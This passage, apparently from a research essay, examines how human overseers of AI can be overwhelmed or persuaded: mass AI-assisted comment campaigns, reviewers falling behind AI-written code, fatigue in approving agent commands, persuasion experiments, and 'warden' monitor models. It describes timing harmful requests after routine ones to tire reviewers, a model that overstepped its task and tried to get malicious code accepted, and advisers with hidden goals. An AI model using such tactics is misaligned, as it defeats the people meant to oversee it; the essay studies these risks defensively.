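Wagner calls the result "information capture", in which a party, deliberately or not, gains control over a rule by supplying much more information than it needs to make its point. Older theories of regulatory capture usually involved officials whom an industry had won over with political support or the promise of a job, but information capture can also happen to officials determined to resist it.

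A company can win this way without convincing its opponents. In Wagner's words, it "need only wear them down". Once the opponents leave, the agency's staff hear from only one side and may well change their minds as a result.

### What the EPA's records show

Most of Wagner's evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An early analysis of the agency's rules on toxic air pollutants found that industry had an average of 153 recorded contacts with the EPA about each rule before the proposal was published, compared with 9 for state and local regulators and 0.7 for public interest groups. Wagner's article says that industry had over 700 times as many contacts as public interest groups, but these averages give a ratio of about 220.

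In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) published the full study and argued that such imbalances affect the content of the rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes this in *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. It puts the final averages for the 90 rules at 170 contacts for industry and 0.7 for public interest groups, and points out that 86 of the 170 were replies that companies were legally required to give. Congress had told the EPA to base its limits on the cleanest 12% of plants, so the agency had to ask companies about their emissions. The think tank assumes the other 84 contacts were also part of this fact-finding, but gives no count to support that. Even without the compulsory replies, industry had 120 times as many contacts as public interest groups.

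The imbalance continued after the EPA published its proposals. In the early analysis, industry took part in every rule and sent more than 76% of the comments. Public interest representatives, which here included state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half of the rules and sent about 5% of the comments. Wagner also cites Cary Coglianese's study of hazardous waste rules, in which businesses took part in 96% of the rules and national environmental groups in 44%.

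These figures show who took part but not why others stayed away. An environmental group might ignore a rule because it is too long to follow, because the group has no money, or because the rule doesn't matter much. Wagner accepts that nobody can separate the effects of information capture from those of understaffing and political interference.

The evidence that volume causes delay is clearer. Wagner cites a workplace safety standard with 105,000 pages of testimony, which the responsible agency took four years to process. For one EPA rule with 481 commenters, staff spent 1,600 hours on the comments in a single week.

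Wagner expects information capture mainly in technical rules that newspapers never cover. When the public is watching, groups on both sides compete for attention and have to make their case briefly. AI could worsen the problem by making long submissions easier to write, but it could also help a small group work through a 200-page rule.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee, starting at $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater they sold, and set rising targets for electric models. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

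GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, reports that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules arrived before the vote through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. In the comment list published by the district, South Coast AQMD, the two largest bundles are 9,331 opposing comments from 13 March and 14,369 from 3 June, three days before the vote. The largest bundle of supporting comments has 1,685. The list doesn't show which comments came through CiviClick.

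CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade publication that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region from the company's database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, a plausible rate for real people. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, said it had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact board members. He did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

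It is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website advertises AI help with writing individual letters instead of identical ones, but the company did not respond to the newspaper's questions. AI might have written every letter, helped real opponents phrase their views, or done very little.

The district examined the emails' language and metadata and contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who would say they knew nothing about the comment could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who had never written to the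 district might be especially likely to reply, or to ignore the message as spam.

### What else could explain the vote

The article reports that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board's decision. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on whether they had. Despite its headline, the article doesn't establish that the comments swayed the board.

The board had other reasons to hesitate. A coalition that included SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, had persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's gas ban. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, and many opponents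 worried about cost. Board member Janet Nguyen said she voted no because of cost. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were "really struggling" and that she wished the plan were "more carrot than stick". The board then voted 7 to 4 to consider milder options.

The emails could still have mattered, since the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way. The reasons members gave don't rule this out, because a member who was worried about cost might have worried more after hearing that 20,000 residents agreed. A researcher could look for signs of this by comparing what each member said about the rules before and after the two large bundles arrived.

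If the emails did influence members, they may have done so without anyone reading them, because a large number of opposing comments looks like evidence of what voters want. If many of the supposed senders never wrote, that evidence is false, and it could mislead even a member with plenty of time who reads carefully. Misleading members this way would be persuasion, and information overload would contribute only by making it harder to check whether the supposed senders wrote the emails.

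### How long the comments would take to read

Suppose five staff members each read comments for six hours a day and spend four minutes on each one. Reading 20,000 comments would take them about 1,333 hours in total, or about 44 working days. The 14,369 comments from 3 June alone would take 32 working days, and the board voted three days after they arrived.

Staff can work much faster when the letters are copies. If all 20,000 came from 50 templates, one person could read an example of each in less than four hours. The district's file of 14,369 comments is under a megabyte, or less than 70 bytes per comment, so it probably lists the senders rather than containing a separate letter from each. An AI platform that words every letter differently would make copies harder to recognise, but organised campaigns are older than these tools. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,000 mass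 comment campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016 in *Lost in the Flood?*.

Staff could also read a random sample of 400 of the 20,000 comments in a day and estimate what share made a particular argument, to within about 5 percentage points. But they would probably miss anything rare. If ten comments pointed out a real technical fault in the rules, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them.

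### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Reviewers can fall behind even when nobody is trying to overwhelm them. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or send back. AI agents can now produce pull requests much faster than people can check them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

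| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

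The company also saw delays. After the order to double output, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final acceptance than others of similar size by the same author. They also received slightly more comments, which suggests that reviewers found them harder to assess and were not just approving them without checking.

It is less clear whether more errors got through. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, especially ones that take months to appear. A low reversal rate could also mean nobody noticed the errors.

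Meta reports similar pressure. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the number of lines in each change by a human developer rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would give reviewers about three times as many lines to check per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This matters for safety because the same companies are building AI systems with AI-written code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI,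 as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

In some places, agents' code is now more likely to be reviewed. In a sample of public projects described in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that got no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by humans. But a recorded review doesn't always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 12,975 agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, of which 7,625 were reviewed only by other agents. People may have read some changes without leaving a comment.

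AI reviewers haven't solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed programmers and found no evidence that reviewing with AI removes the difficulty of keeping up. The survey can't show that AI reviewers don't help, because the programmers with the longest review queues may be the first to try them.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

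*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers changed over time. Using 2025 data on 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, it compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews and the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

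Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about changes with fewer faults. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

The typical wait between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The wait includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't show that people read more slowly. A change could sit unread for 13 hours and then get a two-minute look, leaving the project with both a delay and a superficial review.

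Researchers could test whether reviewers had become less careful by inserting code changes with known faults at random points in their queues. If reviewers approved more changes over time but caught as many of the planted faults as before, better code would be a likelier explanation than less careful review.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, such as one that deletes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people judge these requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

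Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in the session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. If Anthropic didn't choose the timing at random, differences between testers could explain part of that decline, since people who click quickly get through more requests.

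The test probably exaggerates how often people miss a threat to their own work, because the testers used a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support a new setting that replaces most requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

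People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions, including seven that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. They approved those seven in 96 of 238 decisions (40.3%), while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers may have done worse because each saw only one bad request among many routine ones, and rare events are hard to watch for, as Bainbridge warned. The tasks also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether that was the reason.

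Users sometimes stop reading an AI agent's requests for approval because the requests don't tell them much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval works.

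Plans seem to get more attention than single commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be easier to understand, or they may be wrong more often. People may also reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety.

### Was the reviewer persuaded?

Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's sixtieth request may have no belief about whether the command is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle these requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An experimenter could check by stopping people just after they approve a dangerous command and asking what it does. Someone who can't answer has barely reviewed the command, while someone who describes it correctly but repeats the agent's argument that it is harmless has been persuaded. Fewer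 requests might help the first person, but the second would need a reason to doubt the agent.

A reviewer with 200 requests may miss the same errors whether or not someone planned the flood, but someone who plans it can choose when the harmful request arrives, while in an accidental flood it could be anywhere in the queue. If the decline in Anthropic's test was due to fatigue, sending 50 routine requests first might cut the chance of a refusal from 17% to 5%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers in this way. The studies of code review and permission requests don't show how often anyone has tried this, because they measured only ordinary workloads and planted tests.

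## Do changes in opinion carry over to decisions and actions?

An overseer's opinion affects other people only when it leads to a decision. Someone can click "approve" on an agent's request without having an opinion about it, and a referee can find a draft fairly convincing and still refuse to sign it. Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions, so they help predict what overseers will do only if people who change their minds also act differently. The few experiments that measured both opinions and actions found that the two were weakly related.

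### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to get some participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or facial recognition, without telling them that this was its aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step.

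People who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the share who signed rose from about 21% to about 40%.

Not all of that rise shows skill at persuasion. The control group had talked about subjects such as fluoride or recycling, so nobody had explained the petition to them or urged them to sign it. A leaflet or a polite request might have produced part of the same effect. AI help has also made less difference in ordinary use. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that the arrival of an AI writing tool on Change.org changed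 the petitions people wrote but not how well they did. But that tool only helped people write petitions, while the AI in the experiments talked to each potential signer.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues used several AI models and sets of instructions, so they could check whether the versions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. They found no evidence of this. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, only correlations above about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second would have been statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link.

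The results for the separate strategies are more convincing. All eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points, although some had no detectable effect on opinions. Conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. How much people felt they had learned also predicted changes in opinion but not signing.

An exploratory analysis suggests this may be because opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Suppose 60 people in 100 support a petition and 20 of them would sign it anyway. If an AI gets another 20 supporters to sign, signatures double even though nobody's opinion has changed.

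Some overseers are in the same position as those supporters. A referee may think a draft is probably right but plan to check one more document before signing. If an AI got the referee to sign immediately, it would change the referee's action but not their opinion, so a survey of that opinion before and after would not detect the effect.

These correlations are across versions of the AI rather than across people, so a person who changes their mind could still be more likely to act. But a developer who compared two systems only by how far they moved opinions could misjudge which is safer.

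Beliefs can also change without much effect on behaviour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Arguing against it had a large effect on the posts. People may hesitate to publicly repeat a claim they only half believe. If so, an official might also hesitate to sign a ruling, though signing doesn't require them to write the claim in their own words.

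### Policies, investments and supplements

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI with one-sided written material, a harder test than comparing it with an unrelated chat. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Depending on the experiment, participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

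About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and argued for one side. For half of these participants, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. Each pair in the table gives the odds ratio for the AI with manipulative instructions, then for the AI without them. A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards.

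| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the AI favoured | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Became much surer of a view the AI shared | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked part of a bonus | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

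The AI did clearly better than the cards in nine of the 12 comparisons of opinions but in only four of the 12 comparisons of actions. In finance, 65% of people who started on the other side switched after talking to the AI given manipulative instructions, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The difference was smaller when people decided whether to stake a real bonus on their chosen investment (62% and 52%), and the numbers who asked to see a financial adviser did not clearly differ.

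On public policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition after talking to that AI, compared with 34% after reading the cards. This gap of 6 or 7 points is much smaller than the 19.7 points in the other petition study, perhaps because the cards had already made a case for the same side. Another difference is that Akbulut and colleagues told their AI to win people over to a position, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to get a signature. A company that rewarded a drafting tool for each approval would be giving it the second kind of goal.

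The two studies also handled opinions differently. Akbulut and colleagues offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion, and counted only signatures on the AI's side. People who still disagreed with the AI couldn't add to that count, so the study's design linked opinion to action. If everyone who started on the AI's side stayed there, about 52% of the people on that side agreed to sign after the conversation, compared with 49% after the cards. On that assumption, more than half of the rise in signatures came from more people being on the AI's side.

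The weak results for health don't prove that people are harder to sway on that subject. The health cards were presented as reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other two domains. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have kept it close to its instructions on this subject.

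Results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to agree to act or commit money, even though fewer of them became surer of their views. But these comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to act or commit money in general, rather than more influenced by the AI.

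### More manipulation without more influence

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the AI with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of responses from the AI without them. Even so, the two AIs did not differ significantly in their influence on policy opinions, petitions or donations.

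Manipulative instructions did increase the AI's influence in some of the other experiments. In health, 55% of participants switched sides when the AI had these instructions, compared with 41% when it didn't. In finance, the instructions made people more likely to become more confident in their existing view. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these differences.

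People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have backfired, or the AI may have turned to them when someone was already resisting.

For an oversight body deciding whether a system is safe to use, a low rate of manipulative language is therefore weak evidence that the system has little influence. The rate is still worth measuring, because manipulating a person wrongs them even when it fails to influence them.

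### Giving money to charity

Text conversations can also affect what people do with small amounts of real money. In the last of their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI that discussed a non-political topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

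Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, a difference of 14.7p. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave about 13p more.

Faisal's statement that AI "raised three times more for charity" fits only the increase in donations over the control group. If the control group had given 30p on average, the AI's group would have given about 51p and the canvassers' group about 37p, so the AI's total would have been 1.4 times the canvassers'. The canvassers also had to work by text, so their voice and presence couldn't help them.

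The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Facts can therefore be part of a successful appeal for action, even though facts about the issue were the least effective way to get petition signatures. The researchers gave Claude only one strategy, so they can't tell whether another would have raised more money.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in all of these experiments again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers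 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Much of the fading seems to happen early. In the levers study, about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month, compared with about a seventh in this longer follow-up. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, an AI presented social media favourably, and about three-fifths of the effect remained after three weeks. The topics and methods differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how fast opinions revert.

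A temporary change in opinion can still affect a decision if the official acts before it fades. Suppose an official's support for a proposal is 45 out of 100 and they approve anything above 50. A conversation raises their support by 12.9 points, to about 58, and they approve the proposal that afternoon. Ten months later their support has fallen to about 47, but the approval still stands. If the decision had been ten months away, the same conversation would not have changed the outcome.

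A moderate shift in opinion can change many yes-or-no decisions when people start near the dividing line. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated answers about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes, the share voting the AI's way rose by 21 percentage points. The estimated rise from eight weeks of covert arguments was 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

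Timing may have mattered for the covert arguments too. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of participants had a conversation that gave the assistant an opening to mention basic income. The effect among them was 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for all participants. Among those who had such a conversation in the seven days before the survey, it was 0.059. The researchers made these comparisons after the experiment, and participants' own choices determined who had a recent opening, so they are only suggestive.

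Many overseers decide right after reading what the AI wrote, and they read new material from it for each case, so a change in opinion doesn't need to last long to affect their decisions.

Some approvals are also hard to undo. Costello and colleagues found that after their AI had persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, later corrections could reverse those beliefs. A correction can similarly change an official's mind, but it can't restore a deleted file or pay the rent a claimant missed while waiting for benefits.

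### From participants to overseers

Several writers doubt that these laboratory effects carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks they probably don't yet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such persuasive AIs should already be visibly affecting politics, but finds no evidence that they are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also distinguishes the ability to persuade from real influence, which may be harder to achieve.

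This objection, like Mercier's point about scarce attention, is strong against forecasts of mass persuasion but weaker for overseers, because they read the system's output as part of their job. The effects on overseers would also be less visible than a failed election campaign, since a wrongly approved draft may look like any other ruling.

AI systems have already tried to influence people with the power to approve something. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a model went beyond its task while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. One attempt can't show how often maintainers would agree, but deciding whether to accept code is much closer to an overseer's decision than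 signing a petition is.

Expertise should help officials most when it concerns the case in front of them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that familiarity with AI, trust in AI and following a wide range of news had no detectable effect on how much an AI persuaded people. An official who is generally well informed and uses AI often may therefore be no harder to persuade. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong estimates, by contrast, had practice at the same kind of decision.

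Accountability should make officials more careful than the participants in these experiments, who didn't have to justify their choices to anyone. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an AI's draft gives an official a ready-made justification, so accountability may make a well-argued draft more attractive if a superior checks only whether the file contains reasons.

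The stakes in the experiments were low, at most a few pounds or a signature. An official's decision can matter far more, but mainly to other people. For the official, approving a draft may take no more effort than signing a petition, while rejecting it may mean more work. Many officials may care enough about the claimant to do the extra work, but these experiments didn't test anything like that.

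Participants also made up their minds alone, while an official can often ask a colleague. Suppose a faulty draft persuades one reviewer in five. If two reviewers must both sign, it gets through 4% of the time when they judge it independently, but 20% of the time when the second trusts the first. A colleague therefore helps most by looking at the evidence before seeing either the draft or the first reviewer's decision.

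The effects of repeated conversations could add up. Suppose a conversation each month moves an official's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. After many months, each conversation would move the opinion from about 7 points away from its original position to about 17, and it would fall back to about 7 before the next. This assumes every conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong if the official tires of the argument.

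The experiment on covert persuasion gives some reason to doubt that repeated persuasion has a larger effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The persuasion consisted of brief mentions in conversations about something else, so this result is weak evidence about a system that argues for a decision every day. Participants also noticed that the assistant was somewhat more biased, and they became less willing to keep using it, but a referee whose agency has bought the tool may not be able to stop using it.

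### The missing study of working officials

Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, asks what it means for democracy if officials let AI shape their decisions. The experiments so far cover separate parts of that question. Researchers have given wrong advice to doctors, cadets and civil servants, but mostly as predictions or short recommendations. They have tested persuasive conversations mainly on the public. The study of consultants using GPT-4 recorded professionals arguing with an AI but had no comparison group.

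The research lacks a randomised experiment in which working officials discuss the kind of case they normally handle with an AI that argues for the wrong decision, then sign a ruling they believe will count. An independent panel would determine the correct rulings beforehand, and no wrong ruling would reach a claimant. Some officials would receive only the case file, some would also get a one-line recommendation, and the rest could also question the AI about that recommendation.

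The researchers would ask a random half of the officials how likely the recommendation was to be right, before and after they used the AI. Asking only half would show whether the question itself made officials more careful. If conversation raised both confidence and wrong approvals, opinion shifts would be a useful warning sign for this kind of work. If wrong approvals rose while confidence stayed the same, tests that measure only opinions would fail to detect the danger.

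The officials would also need a way to reopen their rulings a month later, as some real agencies allow. Those who had returned to their original opinions by then might correct their mistakes, or they might never look at the file again.

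## Which safeguards help an overseer resist misleading advice

Most safeguards work against one kind of influence and do little about the others. Telling people the correct answer after each decision exposes an adviser that is often wrong, but it strengthens their trust in one that has been right so far. A page limit gives a regulator less to read but doesn't keep out false claims. Researchers have tested several safeguards for individual overseers, mostly on volunteers doing simple tasks, while the case for reforming institutions rests more on argument than on experiments.

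### A second model that watches the conversation

Questioning an AI in the same chat can just produce more arguments for its original answer, so an overseer may need help from outside the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave some of their 120 online participants a "warden", a second language model that read their conversation with an AI adviser as it happened. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden could send the participant a private note of two or three sentences, but it couldn't block or change the messages themselves.

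Each participant made four decisions in random order. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company board, and which of three simulated funds to invest in. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of these decisions, picked at random, and was honest in the other two. Hidden goals included getting the weaker candidate hired and selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

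Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task, 38 in the board task and 19 in the hiring task, though the fall in the hiring task could be due to chance. No group decided without an adviser, so the 65.4% includes people who would have made the wrong choice anyway. The fall is still good evidence that the warden helped, because the researchers decided who had one.

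The warden also made people too suspicious of honest advisers. After talking to one, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without. In the hiring task, the warden often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant. In the file task, the harm may be smaller than the drop suggests, because people who refused access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as a single file. In the board task, people with a warden chose the better option more often. The study included only 240 conversations with honest advisers, so the 8.6-point average is a rough estimate.

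Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading advisers are. Suppose 10 advisers in 100 are misleading and every wrong decision does equal harm. The warden would prevent 3.5 wrong decisions (35% of 10) and cause about 7.7 (8.6% of 90). At these rates, it would reduce total mistakes only if at least about one adviser in five was misleading. An agency that expects far fewer could limit the warden to decisions where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless refusal, such as when an AI agent asks for access to private files.

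Wachowiak and colleagues also tested tailoring. Each participant had two conversations with a misleading adviser, and in one of them the adviser received the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. Tailoring had no significant effect in any task. The estimates ranged from a loss of 18.8 points in the hiring task to a gain of 20.1 in the board task, so the study was probably too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

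The researchers told the warden to look for inconsistent claims and tactics such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure, so it is best suited to detecting persuasion in conversation. A calmly worded draft ruling that cites testimony no witness gave shows none of these signs, and a warden that hadn't read the case file would probably miss it. A warden also has little to detect when an overseer believes a plain recommendation because the adviser has always been right.

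### The warden has to be trustworthy too

A warden is another AI adviser, and overseers may defer to it too. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although most had little experience with similar systems. A warden with its own agenda could call an honest adviser manipulative, and the adviser couldn't respond because the warden's notes are private. The study's false alarms show that such notes can change decisions even when the accusation is wrong.

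A warden can also share the adviser's faults. In the user study, both were Google models. If two models have learned from the same outdated source that a repealed rule is still in force, the warden won't flag the error when the adviser cites the rule. Using a warden from a different developer makes this less likely, though developers train on much of the same text. In Cody Rushing's scenario, where AI systems collude, adding a warden might only give the politician another source that seems independent but isn't.

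The warden may not need to be as capable as the adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models also played the decision-makers. Misleading advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. That fell to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. An agency could therefore use a small, long-tested model as its warden and run it on its own computers, which would also keep claimants' records private.

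These simulations are a weak guide to human behaviour, because the models followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did, but they are more useful for comparing designs. Misleading advisers did 23 points better when the warden could send only a fixed risk warning than when it could explain its concern. Telling the decision-making model to be sceptical worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better.

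An agency should test a warden on honest conversations as well as misleading ones. A warden that raises the alarm in every conversation would catch every misleading adviser, but overseers would soon learn to ignore it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring overseers to record their own answer before they see the AI's advice is meant to keep them from accepting that advice without thinking it through. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs with 199 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it.

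Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate the problem. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so an agency might see the least improvement among the staff who most need it.

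Overseers who decide before hearing an AI's advice can still be persuaded by it. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered before talking to the AI, yet an adviser with a confirmed record talked most of them out of a correct belief. But the first answer is a record of what the overseer thought alone. If a referee reverses 30 rulings after reading the AI's drafts, a supervisor can check whether the evidence justified those changes.

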